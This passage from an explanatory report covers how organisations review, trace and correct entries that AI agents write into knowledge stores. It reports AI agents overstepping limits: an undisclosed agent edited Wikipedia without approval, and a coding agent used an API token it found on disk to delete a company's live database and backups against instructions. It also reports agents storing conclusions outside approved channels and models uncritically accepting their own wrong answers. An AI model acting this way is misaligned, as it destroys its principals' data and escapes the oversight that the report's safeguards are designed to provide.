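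In early March, before the English-language site adopted the ban, an AI agent broke both the bot policy and the narrower guideline from November. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an account that created several articles and edited others, mostly on AI safety and forecasting. Volunteers who review every new article recognized the style on 6 March. The account then admitted to being an AI agent, and an editor blocked it. The agent later wrote in a blog post, which Gizmodo quotes, that it had been editing for weeks, that it had never applied for approval, and that the block was fair.

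The gate for new articles worked in this case, though perhaps only because the writing was recognizable. The bot rules did not catch the agent. *The Wikipedian* explains that they were designed for software that edits very fast, whereas an agent can work at a human pace. Less than two weeks later, editors reported another suspected agent, which hid its location and ignored warnings. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that OpenAI agents had attempted edits without the required disclosure and approval (Greig, 2026).

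A company can enforce such rules much more easily than Wikipedia, which lets strangers open accounts and has to guess from their behavior which ones are software. A company issues every login, so it can give each agent an account with narrow rights and refuse everything else. It does not have to identify agents by their writing style, which is unreliable because some people write like language models, according to the English Wikipedia guideline.

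The ban itself is less useful as a model. Wikipedia has many volunteers who want to write articles, some of whom value human authorship for its own sake, whereas few engineers want to write closing notes. These sources also don't measure whether articles became more accurate after the ban.

Agents can be allowed to propose changes without being allowed to edit. In June, Wikipedia co-founder Jimmy Wales ruled out direct editing by AI (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*), but he thought agents could usefully alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss (InternetUA, 2026, *Нема довіри. Вікіпедія не дозволить штучному інтелекту редагувати статті*). *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* describes a user who had GPT-5 Thinking look for errors in each day's featured article. It suggested 56 in a month.

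### How software projects review changes

Software developers have the closest existing equivalent of the queue. A contributor changes a copy of the code and submits a pull request, which shows the differences line by line. Automated tests run on the new version, and someone with permission decides whether to merge it into the main copy. Many projects block direct changes to the main copy, even by their own senior developers.

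AI agents make pull requests very easy to produce, and some projects now struggle with them. In April, developers of the OpenStreetMap website discussed what to do about requests that people had submitted using AI and almost no effort of their own. In *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?*, Norman (2026) had planned to suggest being stricter with requests that fail the automated tests, but when he looked at the data, he found that most of the AI requests passed. He also doubted that a written policy would help much, because the people who make the least effort are unlikely to read it.

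Norman's comment is a single remark about one project and includes no figures, but it gives reason to doubt that software can filter the queue. Code is unusually easy to test because a computer can run it, and no such test exists for the statement that an expired certificate caused an outage. A company should expect automatic checks to catch missing fields and broken links, but to let through most entries that are well formed and wrong.

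### Does a queue remove the benefit of agents?

A good argument against making every entry wait for a person is that the company might as well have the person write it. Most of what the support agent did for ticket 4127 didn't need to wait. It restarted the server, told the employee that the service was back and closed the ticket, all in the middle of the night. Only the reusable instructions had to wait, and nobody needed those until weeks later.

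Reviewing only the articles can save a lot of time. Suppose agents close 200 tickets a week and propose 30 articles from them, and each review takes five minutes. Reviewing the articles would take two and a half hours a week, while reviewing every ticket would take almost seventeen. The company can reduce the work further by asking for an article only when a fault recurs.

A review queue fails if agents propose more than people can review. If agents make 40 proposals a week and people have time to review 30, the backlog reaches 520 within a year, and reviewers will be tempted to approve entries unread. The company should limit how many open proposals each agent can have and let old ones expire. Wikipedia limits how fast bots can edit on the same principle.

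Reviewers also need to be able to reject entries quickly. Wikipedia's editors let administrators delete some AI-generated articles without the usual discussion. One editor explained in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* that generating articles quickly is a problem unless editors can delete them just as quickly. The policy covers articles with signs that any reasonable human review would have removed, such as references that do not exist. A reviewer in a company should likewise be able to reject a proposal in seconds if its source is missing or invented, without checking whether its claim is true.

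Waiting for review still loses some of the benefit. If an agent finds a correct repair on Monday and the fault returns on Tuesday, the article about the repair may still be in the review queue. The engineer can look in the working store, but an agent would have to call her first. For a service where an hour's outage is very expensive, the company may need a reviewer on duty at night.

### Will people and agents write somewhere else?

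Strict rules can also drive information out of the official system. Staff at the Canadian defence operations centre bypassed their log partly because it was awkward to use. Carruthers-Taylor observes that staff rarely think about whether the evidence is complete, because they are focused on getting their work done. If approving a runbook takes a week, engineers will post the commands in a chat channel, which will then become the knowledge base.

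An agent that cannot write to the wiki may still leave its conclusions in a comment field, a file name or a shared folder, where the next agent reads them. It may do this simply because it has a task to finish and only one place left where it can save text.

The best answer is to make the working store easier to use than the alternatives. Staff and agents should be able to write there without approval, and the system should fill in as much of the mark as it can. The strict rules then apply only to promotion. Duranti and MacNeil expected organizations to apply their controls selectively, depending on how reliable each type of record needs to be. Carruthers-Taylor recommends a central system for high-value records and lighter rules for routine content.

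The company can also close the other routes for agents, because it controls their tools. It can list every field and folder that each agent can write to and treat all of them as working stores. It cannot do this with staff, who will always have chat and email, but it can find out what they are doing. The 1998 rules require the organization to gather feedback from officers, check whether offices follow the rules, and revise the system where necessary. After an outage, for example, the company could ask the engineers where they found the instructions they used. If they usually found them in a chat channel, the approval process is too slow or the trusted store lacks what they need, and stricter rules would make the problem worse.

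## How much can review by people or machines be relied on?

Promotion protects a trusted store only if the review catches errors. In most of the experiments below, reviewers missed a large share of the errors. Reviewers can also approve something after checking the wrong thing.

### What a check can establish

A reviewer may confirm that an entry matches its sources, that the sources are correct, or that someone with the authority to issue the entry did so. The table applies each check to the certificate article that came from ticket 4127.

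| What the reviewer checks | How | Result for the certificate article |
|---|---|---|
| The text matches its source | Compare the article with ticket 4127 | Passes, because the ticket does blame the certificate |
| The source is right | Compare the ticket's stated cause with the server's logs | Fails, because the logs show a full disk |
| An authorized person issued it | Ask the owner of the ordering-service runbooks | Fails, because nobody issued it |

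Only the comparison with the server's logs would have revealed the mistake. The question about authority would have delayed the article, but an owner who trusted the ticket would then have approved it.

Comparing a text with its source takes the least effort of any check and is the easiest to automate. In the support agent's case, it would have been more useful one step earlier, when the closing note was written. The agent's session showed an expired certificate, a renewal and a restart, but nothing to connect the certificate with the failed connections. A strict reviewer comparing the note with the session would have marked the stated cause as unsupported, but would not have learned the real cause.

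### People reviewing AI drafts

In a simulation, Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies to edit and send. Four of the drafts contained errors. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each one, and the physicians missed two-thirds of them on average. Only one physician corrected all four. In a survey afterwards, 90% agreed the drafts were trustworthy.

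Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes faulty drafts, including one that answered a message about a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, with general advice about stomach viruses. Five physicians noticed that error. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged.

Suppose 10% of the entries in a queue are wrong, and reviewers approve every correct entry but miss two-thirds of the errors. About 6.9% of the approved entries will still be wrong. That is better than 10%, but readers who see that a person approved an entry will probably expect a much lower error rate.

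Review has worked well elsewhere. *For the record*, a survey of research on automated clinical notes, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Review may work better there partly because speech recognition often garbles words visibly, while a language model's mistakes read smoothly. An AI agent's closing note is more like the drafted replies.

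Missing information is hard for people to spot even when they have the source. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians edited AI summaries with the original text beside them. Their edits lowered the omission rate by about 12 percentage points, whether or not software had flagged missing sentences for them, though three people are too few to settle much.

### Automation bias and the "human-reviewed" mark

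Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, highlights an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct so that the radiologists would come to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

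When a suggestion supposedly from an AI was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A company therefore can't solve the problem just by having its best engineer do the review. The suggestions did not come from a working product, so these figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not how often a real tool misleads them.

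*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a smaller effect among pathology experts, who made their own estimates before they saw the AI's advice. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), they abandoned a correct judgment to follow wrong advice. In 29 others, the advice led them to correct a mistake. The 560 include cases where the advice was right, so the rate when the advice was wrong must be higher. Time pressure did not change this 7% rate, but it made the resulting errors larger.

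The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that deciding first protects people. A company could easily try it, though, by showing the reviewing engineer the logs and asking her for the cause before showing her what the agent wrote.

Better agents may also make reviewers less careful. Biro and colleagues suggested that the physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, says that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check. It also says that explanations do not reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. An engineer reviewing ticket 4127 would probably find one line of the disk log more useful than a paragraph of the agent's reasoning.

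All this makes the "human-reviewed" tier in Google's OKF easy to overrate, since a faulty draft that a physician sent without reading could still have qualified. Companies that sell AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, similarly offer the reassurance that a clinician signs every note. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes from three such products before any clinician had edited them and found verified failures in about a third.

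A more accurate approval mark would state what the reviewer did, such as "cause compared with the disk log for 02:00 to 03:00" or "read for form only". Software can also record which sources the reviewer opened. If there were none, the approval should count for very little.

### Models checking models

A language model can check every entry at any hour without getting tired, but it has particular trouble with missing information. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured this weakness in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, using pairs of clinical notes that were identical except for one fact they had removed, added or altered. The checking model also had the transcript of the consultation.

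Across eight versions of the check, the model scored the flawed note below the sound one in 79% to 94% of pairs when the researchers had added or altered something, but in only 50% to 63% when they had removed something. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues work for a company that evaluates AI systems, so they have an interest in the subject. They point out that the physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors, so people may not share this weakness.

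The checks improved when the model first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones, while another caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) describes a similar gain on chains of reasoning with missing steps. Replacing a generic prompt with one that named the types of error raised the share of omissions found from 31% to 79%, with the same rate of false alarms.

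The closing note on ticket 4127 also didn't mention that nobody had looked at the disk. A model asked whether the note is complete will probably approve it. The company could instead list what to rule out in any outage, such as disk space, memory, certificates and recent changes, and have the model check the note for a result for each, which would be missing for disk space. Somebody has to write that list in advance, because the agent's session never mentioned the disk.

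#### Shared errors

A second checker adds little if it misses the same errors as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how more than 350 models answered multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, when chance would give 33%. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

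*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. For human forecasters, the correlation is typically 0.1 to 0.3.

A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose that each of two checkers misses a share m of errors, and that the correlation between their misses is r. The share that both miss is

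m² + r·m(1 − m).

If two checkers each miss 40% of errors and their misses are independent, 16% of errors get past both. With a correlation of 0.2 between their misses, that rises to about 21%. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 34%, so the second checker hardly helps. Forecasting is a different task from checking tickets, so a company would have to measure the correlation for its own checkers.

Machine review is least reliable when a model checks its own work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers by a different family of models. Models that solved the problems better were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

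*Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias in six small models that answer questions about medical images. The models accepted 71% of wrong answers on average. A model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher if the answer was its own, even in a fresh session with no indication of who had written it. The models apparently repeat their mistakes. When they solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, they gave the same answer or a compatible one in 79% of cases.

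There is little evidence on whether using a different model to review documents helps, though it seems sensible. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that one model had written. Two reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a stronger outside model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the outside model, so the gain may have come from the outside model's ability rather than from using two different models. A small outside model was no better than the original one. Song also found gaps in the records of the same-model reviews.

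The models in these experiments are older than the best models of late 2026. Newer checkers are surely more capable, but so are the agents whose work they check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that stronger models' errors are harder to detect because these models seldom make obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves.

#### Giving the checker new evidence

A model can usefully check its own work if it consults something it did not use the first time. *VeriHarness* (2026) attributes the gains from such checks to looking up a source or recomputing a value for one specific claim, and warns that errors can still go unnoticed in claims nobody examines. Jin and colleagues had models choose a small observation that could prove each answer wrong, then make that observation without seeing the answer. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers by 14.6 percentage points compared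 with the best alternative they tried.

For ticket 4127, the company should therefore give the checking agent access to the server's logs and ask how full the disk was when the alarm went off. If the company instead asks whether the closing note is right, the checking agent may repeat the support agent's inference.

Instructions should not reassure the reviewer about the writer's accuracy. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) had an AI reviewer check short reports, each with nine figures from company filings. When told that the writer's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per report and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of reports, compared with none when given the true rate.

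### Attested computation

Ordinary software can check some claims without judgment. OKF has an entry type for this, called an attested computation, which ties a reported number to an approved way of calculating it. McVeety and Hormati give the example of an invented retailer's year-to-date revenue.

The entry contains the approved database query. An agent may fill in the blanks the entry declares, such as a date, but may not write or edit the query. A program called the executor runs the query and returns a receipt with a job number, the query that ran, and the result.

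Another program, the attester, then inspects the receipt without using a language model. In the example, it strips comments and extra spaces from the approved query and the one that ran, capitalizes the keywords, and compares the two. It also compares the number the agent wants to report with the result in the receipt. If anything differs, the software refuses to show the number. An agent that adds a filter or uses a different table will fail the check, whatever explanation it gives.

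This check is much stronger than asking a person or a model to look the number over, but it confirms very little. McVeety and Hormati acknowledge that a number can pass when the approved query uses an outdated definition. It can also pass when the data in the tables is wrong, or when the agent fills in last year's date and reports that date but the reader wanted this year's. The attester also doesn't check the agent's explanation of why revenue fell.

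The format does not store each run's result with the entry, so a company that may have to defend a figure later should save the receipt and the attester's verdict as records.

No query can confirm that a certificate caused an outage, but an approved query could return how full the disk was when the alarm went off, and the outage ticket form could require that figure. The support agent might still have blamed the certificate, but the ticket would have shown "disk 100% full" next to its guess.

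### What a random sample can show

A company that can't review everything can check a random sample. If a share p of entries is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen entries are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 5% and a sample of 59, this is

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048.

So if 5% or more of the entries were wrong, a sample of 59 with no errors would turn up less than 5% of the time. A company that gets such a sample can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 5%. The sample it needs for any other limit is

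n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p),

or roughly 3/p. For a limit of 1%, the answer is 299. These numbers hold only if the sample contains no errors at all. With one error, the company needs 93 entries instead of 59 to support the 5% limit.

They also hold only if the person checking the sample finds every error. If she finds only a third, as the physicians did, she needs to check 179 entries without finding an error to support the same limit. A company can estimate the share its own reviewers find by occasionally adding drafts with known errors to the review queue, as long as the system prevents those drafts from being promoted. It first has to define what counts as an error. *One note in three* found verified failures in 28% to 97% of sampled notes, depending on the standard.

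Sampling is an unreliable way to catch planted entries because there may be very few of them. In a store of 10,000 entries, a random sample of 299 has only a 3% chance of including a single planted entry. For a 95% chance, the company would have to check 9,500 entries. Even if the sample includes the planted entry, the reviewer might approve it, since the attacker wrote it to look right.

Sampling can also miss rare but serious errors. If one entry in a thousand contains a dangerous instruction, a sample of 299 entries has a 74% chance of containing none. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is no higher than one in a thousand, the company would have to check 2,995 entries and find no errors. It would have to repeat the check whenever it changed the agent's model or instructions.

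Sampling from the list of entries also gives an article that nobody opens the same chance of review as one that every agent retrieves. A second sample is worth drawing from the search log, so that the entries people and agents use most are the most likely to be picked. The certificate article would then be more likely to be reviewed once agents began to retrieve it, though it could already have misled somebody by then.

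### Where to spend review effort

Lijo gives a formula for when checking is worth the time. Let k be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there, c the minutes lost later if nobody finds it, and R the minutes it takes to fix once found. Under his assumptions, checking pays when the error rate is above

k / (c − R).

Suppose k is 5 and R is 10. If an error in a routine closing note wastes 40 minutes of its one reader's time, checking such notes is worthwhile only when more than about 17% of them are wrong. The threshold falls to about 0.08% for runbooks if an error wastes 600 minutes for each of ten engineers. The same agent's notes could therefore need almost no review, while its runbooks need careful review.

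Reuse raises c because the error affects every reader, and c is lower when the damage is easy to undo. When somebody could be injured or the company could lose data for good, measuring the harm in minutes makes little sense, and a person should always check. The rules in the table follow from this.

| Entry | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to get wrong, few readers, easy to undo | Closing note on a routine ticket | Software checks the form, and a person checks a random sample against the logs |
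| Cheap to get wrong, many readers | Help article on resetting a password | A person tries the steps once, and again when the system changes |
| Expensive to get wrong, but easy to undo | Runbook for restarting a service | The owner checks each stated cause against evidence and tries the steps on a test server |
| Hard or impossible to undo | Instruction to delete files, or an allergy warning in a patient's file | Two people reach their own conclusions from the evidence before they see the draft |

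An entry can move down the table after somebody has reviewed it. Ticket 4127 belonged in the first row until the knowledge agent turned it into instructions. The system should therefore request a new review whenever a proposed runbook cites a closing note, and the reviewer should check the cause against the server's logs.

Careful checks take longer than the five minutes per article assumed earlier for the review queue. If comparing an article's stated cause with the logs takes 20 minutes, reviewing 30 articles a week takes ten hours. An owner with only two and a half hours should check seven articles properly and leave the rest in the working store.

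## How can an organization trace and correct a bad entry?

Because review misses many errors, an organization must also be able to investigate entries that people have already relied on. Canada's Department of National Defence could not do this with its operations centre's logs of messages from Somalia, where Canadian soldiers had shot intruders and beaten a teenager to death. The Somalia Inquiry wanted to know whether officials had later withheld or altered information. The logs had empty entries and missing or duplicate serial numbers. According to the inquiry, military investigators who began work in October 1995 could not determine whether the cause was poor operating procedures, insufficient training, a lack of system audits or deliberate tampering.

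Investigators needed evidence to choose between these explanations, and the centre should have been collecting it all along. The table lists evidence that could have helped, with the equivalent for records that AI agents write.

| Possible explanation | Evidence that would have helped | Equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Poor operating procedures | A written procedure to compare with the entries | The agent's instructions and template on the day it wrote the entry |
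| Insufficient training | Training records, and the name of the operator on each shift | Error rates for each version of the agent |
| Lack of system audits | Earlier audits showing when the gaps began | Regular checks for gaps and duplicates |
| Deliberate tampering | A log of changes that operators could not edit, and a copy held elsewhere | The same |

The troops also kept logs, which investigators could have compared with the centre's, but several of those were missing too. Inquiry staff found one set in a filing cabinet at a base in Ontario, and the defence department eventually reported that water had destroyed another. Many of the logs that were never found covered critical periods.

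The lack of evidence also hurt anyone at the centre who had done nothing wrong. In 1996 The Independent reported the inquiry chairman's announcement that investigators had found computer records "modified and partly erased". The final report does not go that far, but an operator who had merely skipped a number could not prove that they had done nothing more.

### What the technical evidence can prove

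A version history keeps every saved revision of a document, with the time and the account that saved it. An organization can use it to prove what the certificate article contained when the incident agent opened it, but it cannot show who was really using the account. On many systems, an administrator can also delete old revisions.

An audit trail covers activity across the whole system. *Procedures for making information electronically available* (2023), from South Africa's Information Regulator, defines it to include who accessed a system, when, what they did and what changed as a result. Duranti would also keep the date and time of each retrieval. Retrieval records matter more now that agents do much of the reading, because the company needs to know who saw a false entry before somebody corrected it. But an audit trail shows only that the incident agent opened the article, not whether the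 article influenced what it did.

Someone with enough access could alter the audit trail itself. A cryptographic hash chain can reveal this. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, and with a good function nobody can find a different text that matches it. The system calculates a hash for each log entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

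hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is entry number i, hᵢ is its hash and H is the hash function. If somebody changes entry 40, its hash changes, and so does every hash after it. An auditor who wrote down the hash of entry 100 can recalculate the chain and see that the result no longer matches.

An intruder who controls the whole log could change an entry and then recalculate all the hashes, so the company has to send recent hashes somewhere the intruder cannot reach. If it sends the latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, an intruder can rewrite at most the last hour of entries without leaving a mismatch.

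A hash chain would have answered part of the question about the Canadian logs by letting investigators distinguish later tampering from careless operation, which they could not do. If somebody had removed or blanked an entry after the system saved it, the chain would have shown a mismatch. An entry that an operator left empty from the start would have caused no mismatch, and a message that nobody logged would have left no trace. Like a cryptographic signature, though, a chain cannot show that an entry is true.

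Duranti points out that audit trails and encryption protect records only while they stay in the live system, so moving records to new software removes that protection. Conversion also changes the stored data, so the old hashes no longer match even if nothing important has changed. MacNeil reports the InterPARES finding that nobody can preserve an electronic record as such, only the ability to reproduce it. The company should therefore check the old hashes just before the move, compare the converted records with the originals, calculate new hashes, and keep a record of all this. For records the business no longer uses, Duranti wants a neutral party to do the conversion.

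None of these mechanisms shows which other entries repeat a false claim. To find those entries, the company needs links between entries and their sources. An article's source field identifies the ticket it came from, and software can use these fields to build an index of everything that cites each ticket. A link shows that one entry drew on another but not which claims it took from it, and an entry without a link may still have drawn on another.

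### Correcting ticket 4127

Suppose the invented company has all of these mechanisms and the certificate article got through anyway. During the second outage, on 27 March, the new engineer finally looks at the disk, frees some space and restores the service. She suspects the 3 March outage had the same cause.

She immediately suspends the article from search, which she can easily reverse if she is wrong. She also stops the scheduled deletion of anything connected with the two outages, because the company deletes server logs after a month and the evidence about the first night would be gone in another week. The article's source field leads her to ticket 4127, and the server's log for that night shows a full disk.

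Next she needs a list of the ticket's descendants, the entries that derive from it directly or through other entries. The software finds every entry that cites the ticket, then every entry that cites one of those, and continues until it finds nothing new. It skips entries it has already seen, because two articles may cite each other. It then uses the audit trail to add anything an agent wrote after opening the ticket or one of its descendants in the same session.

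| What the search finds | How it finds it | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate article | It cites ticket 4127 | Replaces it with a corrected article |
| Two later tickets that blame a certificate | They cite the article | Checks each against its own logs |
| A monthly outage summary for managers | It cites ticket 4127 | Sends the managers a correction |
| A note in the incident agent's memory to renew the certificate first | The agent opened the article in the session where it wrote the note | Removes the note from active memory and keeps a copy for investigators |
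| Old passages in the search index | A search for the article's wording | Rebuilds the index |

The engineer has to decide how many of these entries to suspend while she checks them. If each entry led to three more, three generations would contain 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 entries, and some may have taken only the time of the restart from the ticket. Suspending them all could leave other engineers without instructions they need. It makes sense to suspend runbooks and agent memory that repeat the claim about the certificate, and put a warning on the rest until somebody has read them.

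The company should correct the ticket by supersession, which means replacing an entry but keeping the old version and linking the two. The ticket is evidence of what the company believed on 3 March, so nobody should rewrite it. A dated correction can explain that the log shows a full disk, that the certificate had expired but did not cause the outage, and that the times and commands in the note are right. The new article goes through the usual approval queue, and this time its owner checks the stated cause against the log.

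An agent may retrieve the old article and overlook the notice that it is out of date, so the old version should stay out of every index that agents search. Investigators can still open it through the link from the new version.

The company then has to tell the people who acted on the article. The audit trail shows who opened it. The notice should explain what to check, because an engineer who used the same instructions on another server and thinks she fixed it won't learn otherwise from "Article updated." An agent can be corrected by fixing whatever it will retrieve next time, but a person may remember the wrong advice long after the article is gone.

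Cleaning up only the original entry would probably not be enough. In experiments by Yang and colleagues, planted text often came back through entries the agent wrote later, and Wang and colleagues describe agents inferring a deleted rule again from records of their past actions. As a final test, the company could give the agents the alarm from 3 March and check what they retrieve and what they propose to do. If one of them still starts with the certificate, there is another copy somewhere. The company should repeat the test after restoring any backup, since an old one can bring the false article back.

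### Why not simply delete the entry?

Deleting the ticket and the article would quickly stop agents from finding them, but it would also leave nobody able to explain why an engineer spent the second outage renewing a valid certificate. Links from the later tickets would break, and the company could not count the mistake when it worked out how often the support agent gets causes wrong.

Undisclosed changes to records also make people suspect a cover-up. In 1993, a radio reporter asked the Canadian defence department for the answers its public affairs staff had prepared for media questions. The staff gave him altered copies without the sensitive parts. Two years later, the Somalia Inquiry ordered the department to produce its documents, which would have exposed the changes. Supervisors then arranged to destroy documents, but others discovered the plan before the supervisors could carry it out.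 *Unavailable documents déja vu* (2009), an excerpt from the inquiry's report, describes these events. The report's executive summary, in *Dishonoured Legacy* (1997), calls suspicion of a high-level cover-up "natural and inevitable" after so much tampering and destruction.

An organization can also lose evidence through routine deletion. The same excerpt describes reports sent to senior defence staff every two weeks. When the inquiry asked for the 1993 and 1994 issues, it eventually learned that every recipient had destroyed them under the disposal guidelines. The commissioners could understand why recipients had thrown away their copies, but not why the office that wrote the reports had kept none. A company could easily make the same mistake with an agent's working notes if the people running each system that receives them assume another system is keeping the original.

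### When an agent deletes the data

A company can correct a false entry from its sources, but it may have none left if an agent deletes them. This nearly happened to PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental businesses. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and the backups stored with it. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The two companies involved each had a reason to blame the other, but their published accounts agree on the main facts.

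The agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a problem with its login details. It looked for an API token, a kind of password that lets software give commands to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* quotes Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, as saying that his company had created the token to manage web domains and that he had no idea it could also delete stored data. He complains that Railway, the cloud provider, gave no warning of this when the company created the token.

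Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, confirms that the agent used a long-lived token it found on disk. Railway's website held deletions for 48 hours in case a customer changed their mind, but deletions made through its API, which the agent used, took effect immediately and nobody could undo them. Railway has since added the same delay to its API.

A single command deleted both the database and its backups because they were in the same storage volume. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* reports that the most recent other copy PocketOS could recover was three months old. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Mallett's *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (2026), and the company got its data back two days later. Railway had at first indicated that it could not recover anything, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's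 entire database*. Particle News' *PocketOS data restored after AI agent wipe* attributes the recovery to disaster backups that Railway kept off-site. Before the recovery, PocketOS staff had been rebuilding bookings from payment receipts and email logs.

PocketOS was lucky that Railway had a copy its customers could not reach. A company should keep such a copy of its own, under a login that no agent can find, and should practise restoring from it. It should also give each token only the rights needed for its task. The agent had reportedly been instructed not to do anything destructive without permission, but it did so anyway. Asked afterwards, it wrote that it had been trying to fix the login problem and listed the rules it had broken. Railway's description of the token and the command is much better evidence of what went wrong than this widely discussed "confession", which a model produced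 after the event.

A 48-hour delay helps only if somebody notices the deletion in time. PocketOS's customers noticed missing bookings almost at once. But if an agent deletes a rarely used runbook on a Friday afternoon, the delay ends before anyone is back at work on Monday. A delay of several months would be more sensible for an organization's records.

Backups are less useful against false entries than against deletion. If an organization keeps nightly backups for 30 days and nobody notices a bad edit until day 31, every backup contains it. A version history avoids this problem as long as the organization keeps the old revisions.

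### Evidence that contains personal data

The logs that help with an investigation may contain a lot of personal information. The support agent's session includes the employee's complaint, and a session from a hospital or a bank would include far more sensitive details. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long organizations may keep data in a form that identifies people, and gives people a right to have their data erased in certain circumstances. Exceptions exist, such as for legal claims, but the possibility that an agent made a mistake is unlikely to justify keeping every prompt forever.

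Other rules forbid deletion. A US Defense Department regulation, quoted in *UD Complaint* (2023), bars its offices from destroying records that are the subject of a pending freedom-of-information request, appeal or lawsuit. A scheduled job that deletes agent logs after 90 days would break this rule unless somebody could pause it.

Deleting records can also harm the people they describe. The Scottish Information Commissioner (2023) traces Scotland's current public records law to the Shaw Report of 2007, an investigation of abuse in residential schools and children's homes. The report found that thousands of records had been lost, which left former residents unable to learn about their early years. Nobody can ask those residents' permission in advance, and a child's file may seem disposable until the child grows up and wants to read it.

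The most practical compromise is to keep different material for different lengths of time. A company might keep full sessions for three months, and longer only if they led to an entry in the trusted store. Few people should have access to them. When the company has to erase personal data, it can leave a marker with the entry's number, the date, the reason and the name of whoever authorized the deletion. Investigators will then know that something was there and why it was removed. The commissioners in Canada could not establish that much about the empty log entries.

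Erasing an entry normally breaks a hash chain. The system can avoid this by storing the text separately and putting only its hash in the chain, so that the hash remains after the text is erased. A short item such as a telephone number needs extra protection, because somebody could hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value to the text before hashing prevents this, if the company erases the random value along with the text.

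### How much does it cost to keep everything?

Storage is cheap if an organization avoids saving the same text repeatedly. A large company that runs 10,000 agent sessions a day, each producing a megabyte of new text, would have about 3,650 gigabytes after a year. At two cents per gigabyte per month, storing that much would cost roughly $73 a month.

But an agent's context window grows as it works, and simple logging software saves the whole window at every step. Over 50 steps of equal length, this takes 25.5 times as much space as saving only what each step added, and raises the monthly bill to nearly $1,900. That may still be affordable, but it is unnecessary.

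Searching and reading the material costs much more. The team that collected documents for the Somalia inquiry first expected about 7,000. By the end of 1996 it had handed over some 150,000, totaling more than 600,000 pages, and the delays contributed to the government's decision to end the inquiry early. A company will spend less on an investigation if each log includes the number of its ticket or article.

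### Claims that agents repeat without citing

*Preserving Attribution and Accountability in AI-Scale Systems*, an essay in Springer Nature Communities, observes that information can survive after the path back to its origin is lost. The essay offers no data, but ticket 4127 illustrates the problem. An agent might read the article and write "certificate problems often take down the ordering service" in a planning memo without citing a source.

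Missing citations make a bad entry harder to trace with each derivation. If agents cite the entry they drew on 80% of the time, software can follow a whole chain of four derivations only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). The audit trail can fill some of these gaps because it shows what each agent opened, but it also includes many sessions where the agent opened the entry and didn't use it. It doesn't show the connection when an engineer pastes a paragraph from the entry into an email and a different agent reads the email.

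Searching for similar wording, or for similar meaning, is therefore a useful second method. The company can also use the overlap between the two methods to estimate how much it has missed, as ecologists do when they estimate the size of an animal population. Suppose that following links turns up 12 entries that repeat the false cause, searching the text turns up 10, and 8 are on both lists. The company has found 14 different entries, and the estimated total is

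12 × 10 ÷ 8 = 15,

so about one is probably still missing. The estimate assumes that an entry without a citation is no harder to find by its wording than any other. Agents that leave out the source may also reword the claim more heavily, in which case the true number is higher.
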